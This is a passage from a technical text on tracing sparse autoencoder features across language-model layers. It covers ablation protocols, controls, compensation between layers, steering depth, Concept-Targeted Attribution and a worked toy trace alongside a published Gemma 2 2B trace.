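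Kaneko and colleagues attribute this to sharing one encoder across layers that represent things differently, so that it fits none of them well. Drift is a likely reason, as it was for the short-lived features of the multi-layer SAE.

The Top-5 ratio alone wouldn't establish this, because it measures whether a feature's links are concentrated, not whether feature 7 in one layer links to feature 7 in another. The poor predictability and weak effects on the output make the conclusion more convincing. Crosscoders avoid part of the problem by learning separate encoder weights for each layer, and they did much better here. But even in a crosscoder, a shared index guarantees little, because one or two layers drove a typical feature in Demou and colleagues' tests.

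## Checking a trace by intervention

Every link in a chain can look right even if no feature in it affects the next. Suppose feature A at layer 10 is active on French function words such as "le" and "dans", and feature B at layer 14 on whole French sentences. Their activations correlate because the same texts activate both. But B may get its information from accented letters, through other attention heads, in which case removing A would not change B. Similar decoder directions show only that a later layer could read what A writes, and a high AUROC shows only that A is active when the concept is present. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats anything read off a feature's weights as a prediction, and tests it by changing the feature's activation while the model runs.

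### The ablation protocol

For a trace, the most useful change is to ablate the feature at some layer *l*, which means subtracting its contribution $f_i\,d_i$, its activation times its decoder direction. The test has four steps:

1. Take texts that played no part in choosing or matching the features, and run the model on them unchanged.
2. Run it again, subtracting the feature's contribution from every token's vector at layer *l*, and let the later layers work on what remains.
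3. In both runs, record the matched feature's activation at the later layer, the score of a probe trained on that layer, and the model's output.
4. Repeat the second run with control features.

Subtracting the feature's contribution from the model's own vector leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Replacing the vector with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the ablation with the effect of the SAE's errors.

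Part of the first measurement can be calculated directly, as in Laptev and colleagues' ablations. The matched feature, with encoder row $w_j$, loses $f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$ from its raw score even if the layers in between do nothing. Suppose this product is 10. If the score drops by 14, the layers in between also responded to the feature and had been adding 4. If it drops by only 3, they made up for 7 of the 10. Recording the raw score is therefore better than recording only whether the feature switched off.

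The probe has the same problem if it reads the layer where we ablate, as in Henry's test, so a probe at a later layer is more informative. To measure the effect on the output, we need a quantity tied to the concept, such as the difference between the logits of a French and an English next word. We also need to check that the model still writes sensible text.

| Matched feature | Later probe score | Output | Likely reading |
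|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Changes | The feature carries the concept forward and the model uses it for this output |
| Falls | Falls | Same | This output doesn't depend on the concept, or later layers compensated |
| Falls | Same | Same | Other features carry the concept too |
| Same | Same | Changes | The match is wrong, and the feature affects the output in another way |

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how far the probe score and the output can come apart. They told Gemma 2 9B Instruct to answer falsely when asked whether factual statements were true, and worked with a known probe direction for truth at layer 20. They ranked the 16,384 SAE features by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in their activations. The two top-50 lists had only seven features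 in common. The researchers then ablated sets of 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe score, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's score three times as much as the features on both lists did, but flipped half as many answers. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so it had not broken down. The results come from one model, one layer and one task.

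### Controls

The random features in this experiment are a weak control because an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so removing 16 random ones usually removes almost nothing. A better control is a random feature that is active on the same token and contributes a vector of about the same length. Tiwari and colleagues have other evidence that size doesn't explain their result. Removing the features closest to the probe flipped fewer answers than removing the features on both lists, even though they made up more of the vector's length (13.9% against 5.7%).

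The second control tests the next-best matches. If feature A's best match at the next layer is B, we also record how ablating A affects its second to fifth best matches there. If all five weaken equally, the ablation shows that A affects a group of related features, but not that B is its continuation. We can also ablate B's second to fifth best matches at A's layer and see whether B weakens as much as when we ablate A. Laptev and colleagues ran a similar test with a random one of the five closest predecessors.

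The direction in which answers change is also informative, but only when compared with the model's original answers. In one test by Tiwari and colleagues, 86 of 800 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and 4 flipped the other way. They take this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so about 12% of the "True" answers flipped and about 4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller imbalance.

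When a dictionary splits a concept across several features, those features need to be ablated together as well as one at a time, though a larger group isn't always better. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features on both lists, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126 because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

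The sign of each feature match needs checking before any intervention, because matching by the absolute value of the cosine accepts a feature that points in exactly the opposite direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a steering test that always pushed the matched feature in the positive direction, an error found only when the code's own tests failed. It also describes a useful measure of specificity that compares the drop in the intended output with the average change in all other outputs.

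### Why a real link can seem to have no effect

Ablating one feature at one layer may not remove the concept from later layers. Another feature, or the part of the vector that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, may carry some of it. Attention can bring the concept back from another token, and a later MLP block can recompute it from the words. Ablating groups of features and removing the feature from every token can block some of these routes, but they don't prevent recomputation.

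Later layers can also compensate for what the ablation removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions even without intervention. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, what one layer adds to the residual stream has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with what the next layer adds. When they removed a layer's contribution, the next layer could switch from opposing that contribution to adding in the same direction, and this effect was strongest in the earlier layers.

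Suppose a layer writes 10 units of French and the next layer normally subtracts 4, leaving 6. If we remove the 10 and the next layer adds 1 instead of subtracting 4, the final amount is 1. The ablation has lowered it by 5, half of what we removed. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a layer's whole contribution puts the model in an unusual state, and that the next layer's response may come from a different mechanism than its usual corrections.

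Researchers have usually called such compensation self-repair, as if spare parts switched on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts were working all along. They asked four models whether statements were true, and found one or two MLP neurons in each that accounted for 53% to 57% of the answer's total effect. They then varied these neurons' signal and measured how other units further on contributed to the correct answer. For a dose λ, the contribution of unit *r* was close to a straight line:

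$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation on the text, −1 is its activation on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. If own is 1 and the slope is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the normal run, 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at −1. The unit follows the same line throughout, but someone who compared only the −2 and the 4 would think that a backup had switched on.

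Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the units' contributions well at two new doses. The researchers tested only one task and selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different for other units or tasks.

Their formula also exposes a problem with setting activations to zero. Setting a unit's activation to *v* gives a dose of

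$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where *m* is the midpoint between its activations on the two matched texts, and Δ is its activation on the other text minus its activation on this one. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 6 on the false version, zero is a dose of −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one. On the false statement, the "ablation" has quadrupled the signal.

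If an SAE feature has an activation of 10 on a French text and 0 on its English translation, ablating it on the French text removes exactly the difference between the two, which is a dose of −1. If a feature is partly active on both texts, setting its activation to its average on the translation is safer than setting it to zero.

Measuring the probe score at every later layer helps distinguish an intervention that had no effect on those layers from one whose effect they undid. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering along a probe's direction at a single layer. The probe scores changed at the next few layers, but the change soon faded and the output stayed the same. Steering across a range of layers changed the output. Measuring only the output after steering the single layer would have suggested that the direction did nothing.

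### Why an intervention can create an effect

An intervention can also mislead by pushing the model into a state that no real text produces. Suppose the natural vectors of some class fill a disc of radius 1 around their average, (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the average and so outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping coordinates in this way eventually produces vectors outside the natural region, for almost any shape of region. They also found that, in real models, SAE reconstructions and two other kinds of intervention shift vectors away from their natural distribution.

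Such a shift can be harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate parts of the network that normally stay silent. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which a network adds up three hidden units and answers A if the total is above zero. No natural input of either class activates the third unit. They added the average difference between classes A and B to the class B inputs, a standard way of steering, and the answer changed to A as expected. But for one of the two class B inputs, the entire total of 0.5 came from the third unit. The network therefore reached its answer for this input by a route it never uses on natural inputs, even though the experiment seems to confirm that the direction carries the concept.

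An intervention may also look harmless in one context and change the output in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the vectors and testing it in varied contexts. They also suggest checking which units it activates, or projecting the changed vectors back into the region that natural vectors occupy. For a trace, we can compare the distance between an ablated vector and its nearest natural neighbours with the usual distance between natural vectors. Ablating one feature tends to change a vector less than steering does, since steering can multiply an activation many times. But ablating a French feature while many other French features stay active still creates an unusual combination.

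### Concept-Targeted Attribution

A concept can depend on hundreds of features, too many to test one by one. Palit and colleagues introduced Concept-Targeted Attribution, which uses an attribution graph to choose which features to ablate. Such a graph normally traces which features led to the model's next token, but a model can recognise a concept without mentioning it. For example, if a harassment report quotes an insult and continues "The platform", the model may predict "removed", and a graph for that token may leave out the features that recognised the insult.

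Palit and colleagues therefore trace the score of a probe at one layer. The features still come from a cross-layer transcoder, and the edges work as before. For each concept, they took 10,000 texts, half of which contained the concept. The probe's direction is the difference between the two groups' average vectors at the last token.

They root each graph at the concept's "belief point", the layer where the average score of texts with the concept rises most in a single step. They prefer this layer to the most accurate one because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so a probe can stay accurate long after the concept formed. They also require the accuracy at the belief point to be close to its peak. In Gemma 2 2B, the belief points were layer 14 for truthfulness, 15 for reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity.

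For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph for the probe score and another for the next token. They then ablated the features found only in the first, only in the second, or in both. These are the resulting probe scores in Gemma 2 2B, with the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed:

| Features removed | Toxicity | Sentiment | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
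| None | 102.5 | 28.3 | −21.4 | 41.9 |
| Only in the probe graph | 41.3 (0%) | −12.1 (0%) | −16.4 (0%) | 29.8 (25%) |
| Only in the token graph | 101.8 (100%) | 28.7 (100%) | −20.9 (92%) | 41.8 (100%) |
| In both graphs | 36.5 (38%) | 0.6 (30%) | −11.2 (17%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The result is clearest for toxicity. Removing about 190 features found only in the probe graph cut the score by 60% and never changed the next token. Removing about 350 features found only in the token graph changed the next token every time but barely changed the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that recognising a concept and producing a token rely on separate mechanisms.

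Much of this pattern follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the features. Features in the token-only group are missing from the probe graph, usually because they have little influence on the probe score, so removing them should hardly affect that score. Features in layers after the probe's can't affect it at all. The ablations do confirm that the graphs predict what happens in the real model, which matters because a graph built from a transcoder can be wrong. But Palit and colleagues report no control with random features of similar strength, so we can't tell how often removing any 350 active features would change the next token.

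The separation is weaker for truthfulness. Ablating the probe-only features lowered the probe score by 29% and changed the predicted token on a quarter of the prompts, while ablating the shared features lowered the score by 93% and changed the token on two thirds. In Gemma, truthfulness therefore seems to depend mostly on features that also help choose the next word. The result for reasoning is hard to interpret because the probe score was negative on every test prompt before ablation.

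The replication in Llama 3.2 1B worked for toxicity. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10 without changing any next token, and removing the token-only features changed every token and left the score at 0.43. Other parts of it failed:

- For truthfulness, the belief point was layer 1, where the probe was only 55.2% accurate. The probe graph had about 11 features of its own, and removing them changed the score by 0.001.
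- For sentiment, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude, but the new score is five times as far from zero.
- For toxicity, removing the shared features raised the score from 0.43 to 0.67, although it should have fallen.

Concept-Targeted Attribution also produces candidates for a trace. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs of different prompts 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. From about layers 8 to 12 onwards, the graphs for neighbouring layers overlapped by about 90%. Some of that overlap is automatic, because a graph for a probe at layer 15 can contain any feature that a graph for layer 14 can.

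### Detection and intervention at different depths

Palit and colleagues chose the belief point over the most accurate layer, which raises the question of whether the layer where a concept is easiest to detect is also the best one for changing it. A concept can often be detected almost equally well at several layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUROC at the layer chosen for the main experiments was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept. For truthfulness in a Qwen model, it was 0.961 at the chosen layer and 0.967 at the best.

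Steering is much more sensitive to depth. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on tasks such as continuing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". By layer 5, a small neural network trained on the activations recovered the right next token 91% of the time. The logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to an intermediate vector, never recovered it before layer 18. Steering towards a chosen answer did almost nothing at layer 13, midway through the model, but worked at layer 24. Across 24 concepts in each of five models, the logit lens's best accuracy predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

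This doesn't mean the model forms the concept at layer 24. Near the end of the model, a direction that already resembles the answer's output token can raise that token's score almost directly, because few layers remain to change the effect.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, sound and images. Probes for emotion worked best at layer 27, the last, but steering worked best at layer 20. Adding a direction for joy at layer 27 raised the measured joy of the generated text by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Adding the joy direction at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised measured joy by 0.55.

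The researchers describe this as a 26-fold gap, but they compared steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised joy by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, and with 30 prompts the confidence interval just included zero. In another of their three models, the best layer for steering came after the best layer for detection. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the effective layers depend strongly on the concept, so testing every concept at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when it would work at another layer.

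Researchers reporting a trace therefore have to state what each layer number measures. "A probe detects French from layer 3", "ablating this feature at layer 12 weakens its match at layer 13" and "steering at layer 18 makes the model write French" can all be true of the same model. Each claim needs its own experiment, and the probe result gives no reason to expect that steering at layer 3 would change the output language.

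## A worked trace

Scoring, matching and intervention can give conflicting results for the same features. An invented model, small enough to check by hand, shows how these conflicts arise and how to resolve them. A published trace through Gemma 2 2B raises the same problems in a real model, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### An invented model with three layers

Suppose that a model's residual stream has only three dimensions, and that we have an SAE with three features at each of three layers. These are their decoder directions:

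| Layer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 = (1, 0, 0) | a2 = (0, 1, 0) | a3 = (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | b1 = (0, 0.8, 0.6) | b2 = (0, −0.6, 0.8) | b3 = (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | c1 = (1, 0, 0) | c2 = (0, −0.96, 0.28) | c3 = (0, 0.28, 0.96) |

All the directions have length 1, so the cosine between two of them is their dot product. The concept is "French text", and we already know that c3 detects it at layer 3. We want to find the feature at layer 1 that c3 continues.

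Going back one layer at a time, we first compare c3 with the features at layer 2. Its cosine with b1 is 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.8, and its cosine with b2 is 0.28 × (−0.6) + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the closest match is b1. At layer 1, b1 has a cosine of 0.8 with a2 and 0.6 with a3, so the chain is a2, b1, c3.

Matching c3 directly to layer 1 wrongly gives a3 instead of a2, because c3 has a cosine of 0.96 with a3 and only 0.28 with a2. The match with a3 has a higher cosine than either link in the chain, but a3 represents something else. The concept's direction turns by about 37 degrees at each layer, so after two layers it is 74 degrees from where it started and only 16 degrees from a3.

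A one-to-one assignment between layers 1 and 3 recovers the right match. There are six possible pairings, and two of them matter:

- a1 with c1, a2 with c3 and a3 with c2 has a total cosine of 1 + 0.28 + 0.28 = 1.56.
- a1 with c1, a2 with c2 and a3 with c3 has a total cosine of 1 − 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.00.

The other four assignments total 0.96 or less. The correct assignment has the highest total only because matching a3 with c3 leaves a2 with c2, and those two point in almost opposite directions. If c2 were (0, 0.96, −0.28) instead, the wrong assignment would total 2.92 and the correct one 1.00. The correct match for c3, which is a2, has a cosine of only 0.28, so any usual cutoff would reject it. The chain from c3 doesn't depend on c2.

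### Settling the match with activations

To decide between a2 and a3, we run four French texts and four control texts through the model and record each feature's highest activation on each text:

| Feature | French texts | Control texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.66 |
| a3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0.34 |
| b1 | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.84 |
| c3 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

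To compute the AUROC, we compare every French text with every control text, which makes 16 pairs. For a2, we count them like this, with half a point for each tie:

- The French text with activation 2 beats all four controls, for 4 points.
- The one with activation 1 ties with the control that also has 1 and beats the other three, for 3.5 points.
- Each of the two with activation 0 loses to one control and ties with three, for 1.5 points each.

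The total is 10.5, so the score is 10.5/16 = 0.66. The score for a3 is below 0.5 because a3 tends to be more active on the control texts than on the French texts, so the activations support the chain over the direct match. The scores along the chain also rise with depth. The third French text first activates a feature of the chain at layer 2 and the fourth at layer 3, as we would expect if later layers combine more evidence. All three features in the chain respond weakly to the first control text, which might be an English text that quotes a French proverb.

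AUROC compares each feature with the labels, while correlation compares the features with each other. Over the eight texts, the Pearson correlation is 0.84 between a2 and b1, and 0.93 between b1 and c3. Across the two-layer jump, c3 has a correlation of 0.72 with a2 and −0.24 with a3. Comparing activations therefore correctly matches c3 to a2, which the direct cosine fails to do.

Eight texts are enough for an illustration but not for a real trace. Without ties, the AUROC of a useless feature would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the scores of a2 and a3 are both within one standard deviation of chance. A useless feature would rank all four French texts first about once in 70 tries, so in a dictionary of 16,384 such features, more than 200 would get a perfect score by chance.

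The last check is ablation, removing a2's contribution to see what happens to c3. Suppose that no other features are active on the first French text, that the SAEs reconstruct it perfectly, and that each feature's encoder row equals its decoder direction, with no offset. The residual stream at the three layers is then

$$2\,a_2 = (0, 2, 0), \qquad 4\,b_1 = (0, 3.2, 2.4), \qquad 5\,c_3 = (0, 1.4, 4.8)$$

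So layer 2 added (0, 1.2, 2.4), and layer 3 added (0, −1.8, 2.4), which partly cancels the original direction. Removing a2's contribution lowers c3's activation by 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 even if the later layers add the same vectors as before. If c3 falls only from 5 to about 4.4, layers 2 and 3 did not respond to a2, and the chain links features that merely occur together. If c3 falls close to 0, those layers built most of its signal in response to a2. Ablating a3 on this text has no effect because a3 is inactive there.

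### A published trace in Gemma 2 2B

Laptev and colleagues published a trace that covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, one of the flow graphs they used in trying to suppress the theme "Scientific concepts and entities". They started at layer 24 with feature 14,548, whose label is about particle physics and the Standard Model. The table lists the closest matches in the residual stream and the MLP outputs, with shortened labels. Like the original, it leaves out MLP features with a cosine similarity below 0.25.

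| Layer | Residual stream feature | MLP feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,403: neglect or care in families | 12,987: quotation marks and dialogue |
| 1 | 13,755: metaphors and scientific terms | 16,168: astronomical phenomena |
| 2 | 12,939: numerical data from surveys | – |
| 3 | 16,138: study results and causes | – |
| 4 | 11,935: particle physics | – |
| 5 | 14,558: mathematical notation or data | – |
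| 6 | 2,452: dark matter detection | – |
| 7 | 16,335: particle physics measurements | 6,110: datasets and classification |
| 8 | 9,666: particle physics data | – |
| 9 | 8,318: particle physics concepts | – |
| 10 | 13,754: technical terms in particle physics | – |
| 11 | 7,614: W and Z bosons | – |
| 12 | 2,812: statistics of quark interactions | – |
| 13 | 4,955: particle physics experiments | – |
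| 14 | 5,262: quarks | – |
| 15 | 9,388: particle physics events | – |
| 16 | 10,649: metrics in particle physics | – |
| 17 | 8,130: gauge bosons | 8,454: gauge theories |
| 18 | 11,987: technical terms in particle physics | – |
| 19 | 15,694: particle physics measurements | – |
| 20 | 12,523: the Standard Model | 601: quantum mechanics |
| 21 | 14,511: fundamental physics | 594: data or performance metrics |
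| 22 | 11,460: theories in particle physics | 14,728: gauge symmetries |
| 23 | 9,592: particle physics | 6,936: theoretical physics |
| 24 | 14,548: Standard Model parameters | 11,342: theoretical physics |
| 25 | 1,646: Standard Model measurements | – |

The index necessarily changes at every step, and the meaning shifts most clearly at layers 7 and 17. Before layer 7, the labels vary from family relationships to surveys and dark matter. Laptev and colleagues describe layers 1 to 6 as being about experiments and abstract particle physics, but only the residual stream labels at layers 4 and 6 are clearly about physics. Balagansky and colleagues found almost no matched features with the same meaning in these early layers.

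At layer 7, feature 16,335 has a cosine of 0.82 with the MLP feature for datasets, but only 0.30 with the dark matter feature at layer 6. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the MLP block added some new meaning to an existing feature, which makes feature 16,335 "processed". But by their own rules, low similarity to the previous layer and high similarity to the MLP output usually indicate a new feature. If the directions of the two earlier features are perpendicular, the squared cosines give each one's share of feature 16,335's squared length. The MLP feature accounts for 67% and the dark matter feature for 9%, so the evidence for a new feature seems stronger.

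A cosine of 0.30 is still far above chance, because the best of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a given feature. But related features often have similar decoder directions, so the dark matter feature could be a neighbour of the true predecessor.

From layer 8 to layer 16, similarity is high to the previous layer and low to the MLP output, and the labels stay close to particle physics. At layer 17, the topic shifts to gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces. Feature 8,130 has a cosine of 0.79 with the MLP feature for gauge theories and 0.48 with feature 10,649 at layer 16. The same calculation gives 62% for the MLP feature and 23% for the layer 16 feature, so "processed" fits better here than at layer 7.

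After that, Laptev and colleagues see a move from measurement towards theory. The labels only partly support this, because those at layers 19 and 25 still mention measurements. Laptev and colleagues also describe the MLP features at layers 20 to 24 as more theoretical than the residual stream features, but the MLP label at layer 21 is about data or performance metrics.

Laptev and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 when adding a theme. The same cutoff would break this trace at layers 7 and 17, so a trace started from layer 24 would keep only layers 17 to 25. Uneven sparsity is unlikely to explain the two weak links, because the SAEs on either side of each link have almost the same L0 in Balagansky and colleagues' list.

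The trace also follows only one of several physics features. It includes only one of the ten features that Laptev and colleagues chose for their theme, feature 14,548. At layer 18, the trace goes through feature 11,987, but the other nine chosen features include feature 1,336 for dark matter and feature 14,053 for theoretical frameworks. Matching forwards from the dark matter feature at layer 6 would show whether that feature leads to feature 1,336. If it does, the trace probably joined two separate lines at layer 7.

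Labels make it easy to explain a doubtful link afterwards. Laptev and colleagues also traced feature 4,230 at layer 12, which is about weddings, back to features about official meetings and agreements. They explain the link by noting that a wedding is an official procedure. The explanation is plausible, but most pairs of labels could be connected in some way.

A contrast set would be a better test of layer 7. We could pair passages on particle physics with passages on astronomy and statistics that contain as many numbers and measurements, then score features 2,452, 6,110 and 16,335 on them. If only feature 16,335 scores well, we could use a probe at layer 6 to check whether the concept was already there in a form the trace missed. Ablating each predecessor of feature 16,335 on the physics passages would show which one it depends on.

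### When a chain breaks

A real trace is likely to break somewhere. The kind of break suggests what to test next:

| What we see | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak match | The direction drifted, a block created the feature, or one dictionary lacks it | Compare the match with others at that layer, then search the MLP and attention outputs and the next SAE's error |
| Several equal matches | The next SAE split the concept, or the two SAEs chose different directions in the same region | Add the features to a probe one at a time, and compare them as a group |
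| Match without detection | More specific features absorbed part of the concept, or the features share a direction but not inputs | Find the texts that the matched feature misses and ablate the features active on them |
| Detection without match | The model first computes the concept here, attention moved it to another token, or the earlier dictionary lacks it | Train probes at the previous layer on several token positions |

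Balagansky and colleagues found that the distribution of matching errors differs between pairs of layers, so no single cosine marks a weak match everywhere. Ranking a link's cosine among the best-match cosines of all the other features at that layer is more informative. If 0.48 is typical at layer 17, the link there deserves more trust than it would at a layer where most features match more closely.

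If a match is weak even by that standard, the MLP output is a good place to look. Droste and colleagues ranked candidate links in Gemma 3 4B by decoder cosine, then checked how many of the links with strong effects under MLP feature ablation were in the top 30,000. Ranking by similarity to the MLP feature recovered 68.2% of the strong effects, against 13.8% for similarity to the previous residual stream feature. They ablated only MLP features, which favours the MLP ranking, but the result suggests that a low cosine with the previous layer should not end a trace.

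It is also possible that the next SAE failed to learn the feature, as often happened when Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed. The test that Balcells and colleagues used for this projects the next SAE's reconstruction error onto the old feature's decoder direction:

$$p = (x^{l+1} - \hat{x}^{l+1}) \cdot d_i^{\,l}$$

Suppose the feature has an activation of 12 at layer *l*. If its direction is still in the stream and the next SAE missed it, *p* should be close to 12. If *p* is close to 0, either the next SAE has captured that direction with other features or the model has removed it. Projecting the next layer's full vector onto the old direction helps to tell these two cases apart.

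**Several equal matches.** With separate SAEs, this is the normal situation. Kaneko and colleagues measured how widely a feature's links to the next layer are spread, using decoder–encoder products. If $p_j$ is the share of the feature's total absolute link weight that goes to feature *j*, the effective number of successors is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

A feature with four equal links and no others scores 4. In GPT-2 Large, the average score was 45 for separate SAEs, 22 for crosscoders and 13 for the paper's own S2S method. A typical SAE feature's links are as spread out as 45 equal ones, so picking only the strongest discards most of them.

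Chanin and colleagues test whether several features share a concept by training a probe on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They count a split whenever adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. At layer 0, adding a second feature raised F1 sharply for words beginning with L, which the dictionary splits by case, but barely changed it for words beginning with N.

The features may also divide the same region in different ways, like the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues compared across seeds. Comparing the subspaces that the features span may then reveal a match that comparing single features can miss. However, a matching subspace doesn't identify the concept. In the invented model, a2 and a3 span the same plane as b1 and b2, and as c2 and c3, but a3 doesn't detect French.

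A matched feature may detect the concept in most texts but still miss some cases. Feature 6,510, which detects words beginning with S, has an F1 of 0.81 but misses "short". To find which features represent the concept in such cases, Chanin and colleagues collect words that an ordinary probe classifies correctly but all of the concept's known features miss. They then estimate how much ablating each active feature would lower the model's score for the correct letter. They count a case as absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. They consider this count conservative because it misses cases where several features absorb the concept together.

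A trace should include the absorbing features alongside the main one. If no active feature has such an effect, the match between the two features may be wrong. Correlating their activations on varied text will show whether they activate on the same inputs as well as share a direction.

Sometimes a feature detects the concept well but resembles no feature in the previous layer. In the invented model, the fourth French text activates c3 but neither a2 nor b1. If every French text did the same, c3 would have no predecessor, and a probe at layer 2 would help show whether the concept was present there.

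Attention can produce the same pattern by moving information between tokens. When Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for a word's first letter, ablating features on the word itself had little effect after layer 17. By then, attention had moved information about the letter to the last token of the prompt. Someone following features only on the word's own token would wrongly conclude that the model stops using the letter after that layer. Probes on both tokens at each layer can locate the move, and the trace can then continue from the last token.
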